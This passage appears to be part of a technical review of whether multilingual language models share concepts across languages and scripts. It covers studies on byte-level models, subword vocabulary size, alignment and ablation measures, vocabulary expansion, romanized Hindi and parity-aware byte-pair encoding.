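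### Why task scores do not locate concepts

Task scores can mislead about how much a model shares concepts across languages. Two models could answer the same share of Russian questions after training on English ones, even if one uses the same representations for both languages from layer 4 onward, which is most of its depth, while the other processes them separately until layer 20 and merges them only to choose an answer. Scores can also understate sharing, because a model that represents a concept identically in English and Hindi may still translate badly into Hindi if it is poor at writing Hindi.

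In *To token or not to token*, Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2023) found that no single type of input did best on most tasks. One type should have if transfer scores mainly reflected how many concepts a model shares. They fine-tuned CANINE, mBERT, PIXEL (which reads images of text) and an English-only subword model on one language at a time, then gave each model ten training steps in a target language. mBERT usually learned to label parts of speech fastest and was slightly better at finding names. CANINE was better at working out which words depend on which, possibly because many languages mark these relations with word endings.

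Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar and everyday vocabulary, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. In the same study, Urdu ranked third among all the target languages for a CANINE model trained on Hindi part-of-speech labels. It ranked second for mBERT and 94th for PIXEL, which depends on how words look. So a character model can transfer between closely related languages that share almost no characters, which is hard to explain by spelling. However, CANINE had already trained on text in both languages, and the ten training steps on Urdu also helped.

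Alignment is not conclusive evidence either, because an encoder can bring the representations of translations closer together without transferring better between languages. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines such cases and compares the direction of the weight changes that improve alignment with the direction of those that improve task performance.

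### New byte modules around a trained trunk

Another way to look for sharing is to keep the trunk of a trained model and replace only the encoder and decoder, which read and write text. If the trunk can work in a new language with a suitable encoder and decoder, its computation may not be specific to any language.

Kirdey and Kanavalau, two employees of Inflection AI, tried this with BLT and described it in the undated post *One Brain, Many Tongues*. They froze the trunk and retrained only the small modules around it, about 4% of the model's parameters, on web text in each language. Each language got its own entropy model to set patch boundaries, and a new rule made every patch start at the beginning of a character so that BLT would not split Devanagari letters. They tested the result on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that covers 122 language variants.

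The company writes that the adapted models beat the original BLT "across languages", but it gives no scores and does not list the languages. It is reporting on its own experiment, in a post that also advertises jobs. The comparison is also uneven, because the adapted models had extra training in each language and the original BLT had none.

Suppose the gains are real and large. The most interesting explanation would be that the new encoder learned to turn पानी into a patch vector that the trunk already treated much like the one for "water". The trunk would then be general across languages, and BLT's trouble with Hindi would have come from its modules for reading and writing. But there are other possibilities:

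- The trunk may already have learned Hindi from BLT's original training data, in which case the new modules only gave it cleaner input.
- The local modules may have learned enough about the language to answer more questions by themselves. BLT's decoder receives the encoder's byte states directly, so some information never passes through the trunk.
- Shorter or better-placed patches may have helped the model to use a long passage, without any change in how it represents words.

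A control that repeats the retraining around a trunk with shuffled weights would help separate these explanations. If the gains were similar, they would be coming from the local modules. If the gains vanished, a researcher could test whether Hindi patches end up near their English translations inside the intact frozen trunk. Finding them there would be much closer to evidence of shared concepts than a reading score is.

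*KazByte* (Akylzhanov, 2026) proposes a related design for Kazakh, a Turkic language written mainly in Cyrillic. Qwen's tokenizer splits a single Kazakh verb form meaning "from your act of running" into 10 to 12 tokens. The design places Qwen2.5-7B, a subword model, between a BLT-style encoder and decoder of about 150 million parameters each. Stage A trains only these new parts, on English and Chinese text. Stage B freezes them and retrains Qwen's attention weights on Kazakh, leaving the feed-forward layers unchanged because they are thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Akylzhanov expects the adapted model to match or beat the original Qwen on Kazakh tests, but the paper does not report any results yet.

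Even a success would be weak evidence that the trunk is language-general, because stage B changes the trunk. The order of the stages is also odd for this purpose, because the encoder never trains on Kazakh. The bytes that begin Cyrillic letters hardly occur in English or Chinese, so the frozen encoder would pass on poorly assembled Kazakh words, and Qwen's attention layers would have to learn to deal with them. A better test of the trunk would train the encoder and decoder on Kazakh while all of Qwen stays frozen. A good Kazakh score would then at least show that Qwen's existing layers can work with the new input, though Qwen may already know some Kazakh.

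### Are shared input units needed at all?

The interest in bytes rests on an assumption that languages need common units to share concepts. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) looked at the opposite extreme by comparing separately trained language models for nine languages, each with its own subword vocabulary, weights and training text. Stray English made up at most 0.1% of the lines they sampled from the other languages' training text.

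The hidden states of two such models use unrelated axes, so a direct comparison finds nothing. For each pair of languages and each layer, Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that best carries one model's states onto the other's. If $X$ holds the states for a set of English sentences and $Y$ the states for their translations, they solved

$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2$$

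The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows $W$ to rotate or reflect all the points together, but not to stretch them or move one relative to another. Such a $W$ can fit well only if the two models arrange meanings similarly. $W$ fitted very well on sentences held back from the fitting, where the rotated final-layer states matched the right translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. The middle layers did even better, and at the best layer English sentences matched their translations 98% of the time in French, 99% in Russian, 98% in Chinese and 92% in Arabic.

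These figures show little sign of a script barrier. In a separate comparison that needs no rotation, difference in syntax was the best predictor of how similar two models were, which supports the view that distance between languages matters in its own right.

Zhou and colleagues used patching to test whether the rotated states also work inside the other model. They gave the English model "The capital of France is" and the German model the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Japan. They then took the English state at the end of "France", rotated it, and substituted it for the German model's state at the end of "Japan", from a chosen layer up to the last. A patch succeeded if it raised the German model's probability for Paris. Across 870 pairs of countries, the rotated states succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 98% for the German model's own states for "Frankreich" and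 about 50% for random states.

The measure is lenient because it counts any rise in the probability of "Paris" as a success, even if "Tokio" remains more likely. The 85% therefore does not mean that the German model usually answered "Paris". The researchers also chose the starting layer that separated the conditions best. When they fixed the start at layer 2, the success rate was 80%, still well above the 49% for random states. In four other languages, the success rates with the best starting layers were between 66% and 85%.

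Models of different languages can arrange concepts in much the same way without sharing any units, because their texts describe the same world. Concept sharing requires one model to use the same representation for both languages, so similar arrangements in separate models are not enough. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the English states without rotating them, the success rate fell below 50%.

Whether a single model will line up two such arrangements by itself is a separate question, and Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that it may not. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed texts about them into the training data of bilingual models. Some facts appeared 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language, some in both and some in neither. They then estimated how much each appearance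 of a fact raised the accuracy on questions about it in language A. If $c$ is the accuracy with no appearances, $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the appearances in each language, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gains from one appearance in each, then

$$\text{accuracy in A} \approx c + g_A\,n_A + g_B\,n_B, \qquad \text{score from B to A} = \frac{g_B}{g_A} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in A, and 0% means that reading it in B doesn't help at all. Between English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% and one with 7 billion scored 5.9%.

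Arabic differs from English in more than its tokens, so they repeated the test with two copies of English. The second copy had the same text and token boundaries, but every token had a different number, so the copies shared no tokens. The score was −2.6%, which is zero within the noise, and a larger model did no better. The two sets of token embeddings had a similar structure, and a linear map could largely align them, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. But the model had still learned the two copies separately, so a similar embedding structure isn't enough for a model to connect two languages.

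Three further results from Gaber and colleagues make it doubtful that this finding is good news for byte models, which give all languages the same 256 units. When they wrote Arabic in Latin letters, so that it used the same tokens as English, the score was −0.3%. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning and kept the Arabic word order and grammar, it rose to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that the words no longer matched in meaning, it fell to 3.0%. Using the same units didn't help unless they also had the same meaning in both languages.

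Bytes carry almost no meaning. The byte E0, for example, begins nearly every Hindi character, so it doesn't help a model recognize the Hindi word for water. This suggests that a byte model should share facts more easily between languages that spell many words alike, and should gain little between English and Hindi. Ziegler and colleagues found the same pattern in retrieval. But this reasoning is incomplete, because a byte model has to build its word representations in layers that every language uses, whereas a subword model has an embedding for each word and can keep two languages apart from the first layer. Building words in shared layers might push the languages together or might make no difference. Gaber and colleagues say that their results do not settle the question for models without a tokenizer.

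The finding also seems to conflict with the shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in large subword models. The most likely explanation is that models share grammar across languages more readily than facts. A model may use one feature for plural nouns in many languages and still fail to recall in Arabic a fact that appeared only in its English training data.

### The missing measurement in byte models

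No published study appears to have used sparse autoencoders, transcoders, a logit lens or activation patching to compare concepts between languages inside a byte-level model. A few studies come near it:

| Study | What it examined in a byte model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Grammar probes on ByT5 in 17 languages | Whether the languages use the same representation |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention and pooled states in a byte transformer | Any language besides English |
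| H-Net pilot models | Activation patching of spans inside and across patches | Concepts, and models of a useful size |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Retrieval across thirteen languages | A model without training on translations, and results by layer |

Harrasse and colleagues showed how to trace features through every layer of a multilingual subword model, and the same method would run on the hidden states of a byte model. ByT5 would suit this test because it covers about a hundred languages and has a subword counterpart, mT5.

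Harrasse and colleagues warn that a transcoder needs balanced text in each language, or its features will favour the dominant ones. For a byte model, the text should be balanced by content rather than by byte count. In the one-billion-parameter byte model that Wang and colleagues trained, 57% of bytes were so predictable that the loss on each was below 0.1 bits, and many of these bytes lie in the middle of words. A dictionary of features learned from every position could therefore end up representing mostly spelling. Training it on states at the ends of words should leave more room for features that represent meaning.

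The basic measurement would be an overlap score for each layer. If $F_{en}$ is the set of features active at the end of "water" and $F_{hi}$ the set active at the end of पानी, then

$$J = \frac{|F_{en} \cap F_{hi}|}{|F_{en} \cup F_{hi}|}$$

With 40 active features for the English word, 35 for the Hindi word and 15 in common, the overlap is 15/60, or 0.25. To interpret this number, the researcher must compare it with the overlap between पानी and unrelated English words, which might be 0.05. Testing the argument about fragmentation requires measuring the depth at which this difference first appears, for many word pairs and in both types of model. The researcher should group pairs that share their spelling separately, so that overlap caused by spelling, as with names like "Paris", isn't counted as evidence of shared concepts.

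Overlap could still be incidental, and patching would test whether the model uses it. The researcher would copy the Hindi state for "France" into an English sentence about Japan's capital. Zhou and colleagues did this kind of patching between models, but this test would use one byte model and no rotation. If the model then answered "Paris", it could use the Hindi state when processing English without any conversion. A stricter criterion than theirs would count the patch as successful only if "Paris" became more likely than "Tokyo".

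The experiment with two copies of English is also simple to run on bytes. English letters use only byte values below 128, so adding 128 to every byte would make a second copy with the same lengths and structure but no bytes in common with the first. For a byte model trained on both, the copies would be as separate as English letters and Devanagari, but would differ in no other way. If facts learned in one copy still didn't transfer to the other, removing the vocabulary would not by itself remove the script barrier.

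## Does a better subword vocabulary bring concepts forward?

Removing a model's subword vocabulary also changes its sequence lengths, its architecture and often its training data. Researchers can test the effect of fragmentation with fewer other changes by keeping a subword model and giving the badly split languages a better vocabulary. If fragmentation delays the processing of meaning, those languages should then reach a shared representation in earlier layers. They mostly do, but in the best experiment so far this did not increase transfer between the languages.

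### Four vocabularies of the same size

Von Rad and colleagues trained 39 models of about a billion parameters each. They trained 23 on a single language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) and 16 on equal parts of English and one of the other four. Every model had 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries. They varied only the tokenizer's training text, which came from 419 languages, 20 languages, the five languages of the study, or the two languages of one pair.

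A tokenizer that covers 419 languages has few entries left for German or Arabic. With the five-language tokenizer, the models read 20% to 48% more text in the same number of tokens, depending on the language.

Better vocabularies moved alignment to earlier layers. For English and German, the MEXA score, which measures the share of sentences a layer matches with their translations, first reached 0.90 in layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer. With the tokenizers for 20, five and two languages, it reached 0.90 in layers 12, 11 and 10, respectively. Most of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8, because alignment in the later layers was fairly high with every tokenizer. The advantage appeared within the first two to five billion tokens of training and lasted until training ended at 30 billion.

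Part of this shift could come from the measurement. MEXA averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and a poor tokenizer produces more tokens that stop partway through a word. Even if two models combined fragments into words at the same layer, the average for the model with the poorer tokenizer would include more of these partial-word tokens.

The logit lens avoids this problem because it looks only at the position where the model predicts the next token. Von Rad and colleagues gave the models a sentence about the capital of France in German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The early layers produced unrelated tokens such as "Human". In all four languages, "Paris" emerged earlier with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice factual questions also rose in earlier layers. The effect was modest, with the models settling on their final output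 token roughly 0.2 to 2 layers earlier.

Chinese was an exception. Its early alignment fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two, even though Chinese then had a larger share of the vocabulary. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so extra entries go to multi-character strings and add little. In an alphabetic language, extra entries are more likely to be meaningful parts of words.

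A model with a better tokenizer also predicts text better, and good models might simply align languages earlier. To check this, the researchers took 80 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, and fitted

$$\text{score} = \text{baseline}_{\text{pair}} + \beta \log(\text{allocation}) + \gamma\,\text{quality}$$

Allocation is the share of the vocabulary that goes to the partner language, and $\beta$ is its effect among models of equal quality. For alignment in the early and middle layers, $\beta$ was 0.33 with only the amount of training held fixed. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.26 with an added control for prediction error or factual accuracy. About three quarters of the effect remained, so overall model quality is unlikely to explain most of it.

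### Do two languages use the same neurons for a fact?

Alignment shows that a model represents two sentences similarly, but not that it uses the same parts to process them. Von Rad and colleagues used ablation to test whether it does. They took facts that a bilingual model answered correctly in both languages, excluding those whose answers are spelled the same in both, like "Paris". For each fact and language, they estimated which 100 of the model's roughly 90,000 neurons contributed most to the answer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward step computes.

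They then set those 100 neurons to zero and measured how far the log-likelihood of the correct answer fell. The unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides the answer's probability by about 2.7. Some neurons help the model recall any fact, so the researchers subtracted the damage from ablating neurons that belong to a different fact. If $d$ is the damage from the fact's own neurons and $b$ is the damage from the other fact's neurons, the causal ablation transfer rate is

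$$\text{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

Here "own" means neurons found in the language of the test question, and "cross" means neurons found in the other language. Take a question in French about which European country has the most people, with invented damages in nats:

| Neurons found in | This fact | A different fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
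| English (cross) | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| French (own) | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The rate is 1.4 / 2.5, or 0.56, which means that removing the English neurons does 56% as much damage to this particular fact as removing the French ones. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 0.74 and would mostly reflect neurons that the model uses for facts in general. The subtraction matters for the real models too, because ablating the neurons of a different fact did three to seven nats of damage, while ablating 100 random neurons did less than 0.02.

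For French, the rate rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with a two-language tokenizer. It rose from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German. There was no clear improvement for Chinese. Controlling for model quality removed a third to a half of the effect, more than it did for alignment.

In German, the damage from both the German neurons and the other language's neurons fell as the vocabulary improved. The rate rose because the damage from the German neurons fell faster, so a higher rate does not always mean that the other language's neurons matter more.

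### Closer representations but no extra transfer

One would expect a model that aligns two languages earlier, and stores more facts in the same neurons, to benefit more from training on both. To measure this, von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a model trained on one language alone, after both had read the same number of tokens in that language. If $L$ is the prediction error in bits per byte, then

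$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

If a French model has an error of 0.800 and an English-French model has 0.796 after the same 11 billion French tokens, the transfer from English is +0.5%. A negative value means that the other language got in the way. The transfer figures below average all four language pairs:

| Languages the tokenizer covers | First layer with alignment of 0.90, English-German | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
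|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Alignment improved at every step, while transfer from English was slightly better with the worst tokenizer. The differences in transfer were too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.42 from English and 0.07 into English). The uncertainty on each average was almost half a percentage point, nearly as large as the average transfer from English, so the experiment rules out a large benefit to transfer but not a small one.

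Good tokenizers helped even though the transfer score stayed flat. They reduced the prediction error in every pair, and German test scores were 5.2 points higher on average with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. The transfer score compares two models with the same tokenizer, so an improvement that both models share cancels out.

The remaining gains may have failed to produce transfer for several reasons. Most of the added alignment was in the first half of the network, and the layers nearer the output were already well aligned even with the poor tokenizers. Prediction error also depends largely on grammar, spelling and common phrases, so storing facts in the same neurons may barely affect it. Finally, the ablation test used facts the model could already recall in both languages. It may have learned each fact twice, once from each language's text, and stored both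 copies in overlapping places.

Gaber and colleagues provide more direct evidence that alignment is not enough. They planted invented facts in training text to test whether the facts transferred between languages, and added a training penalty that pushed the hidden states of matching English and Arabic passages together. Even with the penalty, training on a fact in one language was only 2.5% as effective for learning it in the other as training on it in that other language, compared with 0.9% without the penalty.

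The vocabulary study used only one training run per configuration, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. All the models had about a billion parameters and were trained on at most 30 billion tokens, and every bilingual model included English. The alignment result is still fairly reliable, because it appeared in several language pairs with separately trained models. The absence of extra transfer is less certain, because larger models may benefit more from a second language.

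### What keeps the script barrier in place

French benefited most from added English, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse. The order was the same with all four tokenizers. The ablation rates were also higher for German and French than for Arabic and Chinese. Fragmentation therefore can't be the main cause of the script barrier, at least in these models.

But the study does not show that script is the cause either. As von Rad and colleagues acknowledge, they had only two language pairs on each side, and Arabic and Chinese also differ from English in ancestry, grammar and word structure. German shares a script and close ancestry with English and still gained almost nothing.

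Gaber and colleagues suggest instead that the cause is that languages in different scripts have no tokens in common. No facts transferred between their two copies of English, which had identical text but separate token numbers. When the researchers made matching tokens share 20% of their embeddings, seeing a fact in one copy was 8.6% as effective for learning it in the other as seeing it there directly. With 50% shared, the figure was 82.7%. When matching tokens only started training with equal embeddings, it was 78.6%, so training made some of those embeddings diverge.

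This could explain why the better vocabularies made no difference to transfer. They gave Arabic more entries of its own, such as whole words in place of fragments, but these were still separate from the English entries. Shared tokens are also not enough for full transfer between real languages. Replacing each Russian word with an English word of the same meaning substantially raised the value of a fact seen in the other language, from 1.9% to 23.3%.

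### Arabic fragments in the early layers

Harrasse and colleagues studied the effects of fragmentation inside small models by following features through every layer in five languages. They had balanced the tokenizer's training text, but Arabic words still took 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English words. They attribute the difference to the structure of Arabic words rather than to an unfair share of the vocabulary.

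The Arabic tokens also matched the meaningful parts of words less closely, scoring 0.10 on a measure of this, compared with 0.42 for English. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing". The Arabic for "the radar", "al-radar", becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar", which joins the article to the first letter of the noun and splits the rest.

To see how this affects later processing, the researchers measured how strongly token embeddings pointed towards the groups of features that a task needs. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence like "Football, cycling, baseball are all", which needs the features that lead it to output "sports". The more a language's words were split, the weaker this connection was (r = −0.82). The Arabic model got the answer wrong, but artificially strengthening the sports features corrected it.

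The correlation comes from models of only five languages, which differ in many ways besides fragmentation. The researchers also assembled the groups of features by hand and tried a range of strengths until the intervention worked. The intervention therefore shows that the features can produce the answer, but not that weak connections caused the error. Another of their examples points to a lack of data. When asked for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English text had no group of features for men and women in Arabic. This group appeared in models trained on at least 12.5% Arabic text, which used the same tokenizer.

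Despite its weaker start, Arabic shared representations with the other languages by the middle of the network, around layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues also trained copies of the model further on single languages. This improved how the early layers assembled words in Arabic and German, but the largest changes were in the late layers, which turn shared representations back into a particular language.

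These results largely agree with the vocabulary study, although one finds sharing despite fragmentation and the other finds that less fragmentation increases alignment. Both find that fragmentation does its harm in the early layers, and both find extensive sharing in the later ones. Harrasse and colleagues kept the tokenizer fixed, compared languages, and asked whether features were active in several of them. However, a feature can be active in all five languages without helping the model match a sentence to its translation. Von Rad and colleagues tested that matching directly and varied the tokenizer within each language pair, so their study is the stronger evidence that the vocabulary changes the depth at which concepts become shared.

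The studies suggest different remedies. If Arabic is still split badly when the training text is balanced, a developer may have to improve where the tokenizer splits words, not just give Arabic a larger share of the vocabulary.

### The same text in different pieces

Researchers can separate the effect of how many pieces a tokenizer makes from the effect of where it cuts, using a model that is already trained. Most text can be split into valid tokens in many ways, but a tokenizer always produces the same split. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, replaced the usual split with random alternatives in 27 languages and tested three models on six tasks. The text stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the tokens.

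Average scores fell by 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Splitting everything into single characters reduced them by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Most of the loss remained among alternatives within about 5% of the usual number of tokens, so the extra length was not the main reason.

So a trained model depends on words being split into familiar pieces, as well as into few pieces. Splitting words artificially in a finished model therefore probably overstates how much fragmentation harms a model trained on fragments from the start. A rare Hindi word may also be hard to process because its sequence of tokens is rare, whatever the sequence's length.

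Ghosh and Jyothi also tested whether the models could match sentences with their translations. Alternative splits made the matching harder for all three models. Languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less than the major European languages, and Thai was the most sensitive. The small effect in Chinese fits the idea that single Chinese characters already carry meaning. But the researchers measured only the final layer, where alignment tends to drop as the model prepares its output, so the results don't show how the splits affect the middle layers.

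The experiment leaves out nine of the most fragmented languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's normal tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters, so there were hardly any alternatives to test.

### Adding words that the model already assembles

Retraining a model with a new tokenizer takes a lot of compute, so vocabulary expansion adds entries to an already trained model, usually the most frequent strings in the target language. Mehta and colleagues chose entries based on which words the model could already assemble from smaller tokens, building on Kaplan and colleagues' method for reading whole words from hidden states.

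Each word that the tokenizer splits was tested with Patchscopes to see whether the model could repeat the whole word from the last token's hidden state in at least one layer. If it could, the word became a new vocabulary entry.

Each new entry also needs an embedding. The method takes the hidden state from the earliest layer that worked and converts it with a rotation fitted on words that already have embeddings. Further training then adjusts only the embeddings. If the model used to finish assembling a Hindi word in layer 5, it now receives something close to the finished word at the input.

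Mehta and colleagues' FragMend extended this from whole words to the larger fragments that a model builds along the way. From as few as 1,000 lines of text, FragMend found two to three times as many new entries as the whole-word method. It was more efficient than that method in all 14 test languages, and no less accurate in Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian.

Initializing the new embeddings from hidden states worked better than simpler methods in most languages with non-Latin scripts, with gains of around 20 points in several of them. In Latin-script languages, averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces worked best. Leaving strings of fewer than three characters out of the added vocabulary raised accuracy on a Gujarati reading test from 55.0% to 68.2%, because short additions can interfere with how the tokenizer builds longer tokens.

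If slow assembly were the main thing holding these languages back, giving the model finished words should make it more accurate as well as faster. But in four sizes of Qwen3.5, accuracy at sorting texts by topic in Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese stayed comparable to the original model's. This is only weak evidence against the fragmentation argument, because the new embeddings are imperfect and the later layers learned to work with the old tokens. The method also can't help with words that the model fails to assemble, which may be the words that fragmentation affects most. Nobody measured whether concepts appeared in earlier layers after the vocabulary expansion.

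### Hindi in Latin letters

Romanizing Hindi, or writing it in Latin letters, lets a model use the Latin-script tokens that make up much of most vocabularies. *RomanLens* examines whether models do something like this internally. When Llama 2-7B translated "door" from French into Hindi, the logit lens showed pieces of "darwaza", the romanized Hindi word, in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Gemma-2-9B showed similar traces in Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Hindi, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. The traces were rare at the first token of a word and reached about 20% of cases at the last token.

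The researchers also had the models translate into romanized text, and the correct word became visible one or two layers earlier than in the native script. This shows how soon a model can write an answer, not how soon it understands the input. In Gemma, the native-script words appeared only around layer 40, very near the output, long after the meaning must have formed.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible first tokens may also favour Latin script, because a romanized word can usually begin with more vocabulary entries than a word in Malayalam script. For "pushpam", the Malayalam word for "flower", the tokens counted included "push", which is also an ordinary English word.

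Activation patching gave a clearer result about meaning. The researchers took hidden states from words in Indian languages, written in either script, and inserted them into another translation prompt. The model produced the inserted concept with almost the same probability whichever script the states came from. A trained model can therefore reach much the same concept from two spellings that share no characters and that its tokenizer splits differently.

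Gaber and colleagues found that romanizing Arabic did not help facts transfer from English, which seems at odds with the *RomanLens* result. But they compared two languages, whereas *RomanLens* compares two spellings of one language.

### Merging for the worst-served language

A developer who trains a new tokenizer can build equality into it. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2026), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed one step of the standard algorithm, which merges whichever adjacent pair is most frequent in the whole training text. Their version first finds the language that is currently compressed least:

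$$\ell^\star = \underset{\ell}{\arg\min}\ \frac{\text{number of sentences}}{\text{number of tokens in language } \ell}$$

It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. The sentences are translations of one another, so every language has the same content. Here is one step with invented numbers:

| Language | Tokens for the same 1,000 sentences | Most frequent pair | Occurrences in the training text |
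|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30,000 | th + e | 900,000 |
| Russian | 45,000 | с + т | 200,000 |
| Hindi | 90,000 | क + ा | 40,000 |

Standard byte-pair encoding would merge "th" and "e". The parity-aware version merges the Hindi pair because Hindi needs the most tokens, and it keeps merging Hindi pairs until another language needs more. The finished tokenizer works exactly like a standard one.

Foroutan and colleagues built tokenizers with 128,000 entries for 30 languages. They measured inequality in token counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, and overall compression hardly changed.

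They then trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them in 22 languages. With a hybrid tokenizer, which makes half its merges by the standard rule and half by the new one, average accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two. English went from 43.0% to 44.2%, Persian from 42.8% to 39.2%, and Hindi stayed at 33.9%. All of these changes were within the margin of error.

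The new rule makes tokenization fairer with no clear downside, but it did not clearly make the models better in the languages whose tokenization it improved. The tests may have been too hard to show a benefit, since the standard model scored 25.0% in Bengali, exactly chance, and only about three points above chance in Hindi. The researchers did not examine the models' layers, so it is unknown whether equal token counts also make meanings form at the same depth across languages.

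### What carries over to byte models

The evidence that early layers assemble pieces into words probably applies to byte models as well, since they also have to do this. The size of the effect does not carry over. Better vocabularies brought concepts forward by giving the model longer and more meaningful units, whereas a plain byte model has shorter and less meaningful ones. Taken at face value, the vocabulary results imply that early alignment would be worse in a byte model. But all the models in that study had about 64,000 vocabulary entries, so it didn't test what happens without a subword vocabulary, and a byte model can also learn to assemble words differently. Byte models that group bytes into patches matching whole words are closer to what von Rad and colleagues tested.

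The result on transfer is harder to apply to byte models. The script barrier remained under all four ways of splitting text, which suggests that another way would not remove it. However, Arabic and English had largely separate tokens in all four vocabularies. A byte model has to build the words of every language in the same layers, so it may behave differently.

Sensitivity to unfamiliar splits can't arise in a plain byte model, which has only one way to split a text. It could arise in models like BLT, whose patch boundaries move with context. A researcher could test this by shifting the boundaries in a trained model and checking whether translations still match.

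Several of these methods would work on byte-level models even where the results don't carry over. Calculating the ablation rate requires only neurons and the probability of an answer, which a byte model gives as the product of the probabilities of its bytes. Patchscopes could show in which layer the last byte of पानी comes to represent the whole word, whereas the logit lens can decode only a single byte at a time. Vocabulary expansion can't be applied to ByT5, which has no subword vocabulary to expand, but it might be useful in Bolmo, which still looks up strings from its parent model's vocabulary.

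Romanization would be especially informative in a byte model. The word पानी takes 12 bytes in Devanagari and four as "pani", all of which English also uses. Adding 128 to each of those four bytes would produce a third version that is also four bytes long but shares none of them with English. A researcher could train three models, each on English and one version of the same Hindi text. If "pani" aligned with "water" earlier than its shifted copy did, shared letters would explain the difference. If both four-byte versions aligned earlier than पानी, their shorter length would explain it.
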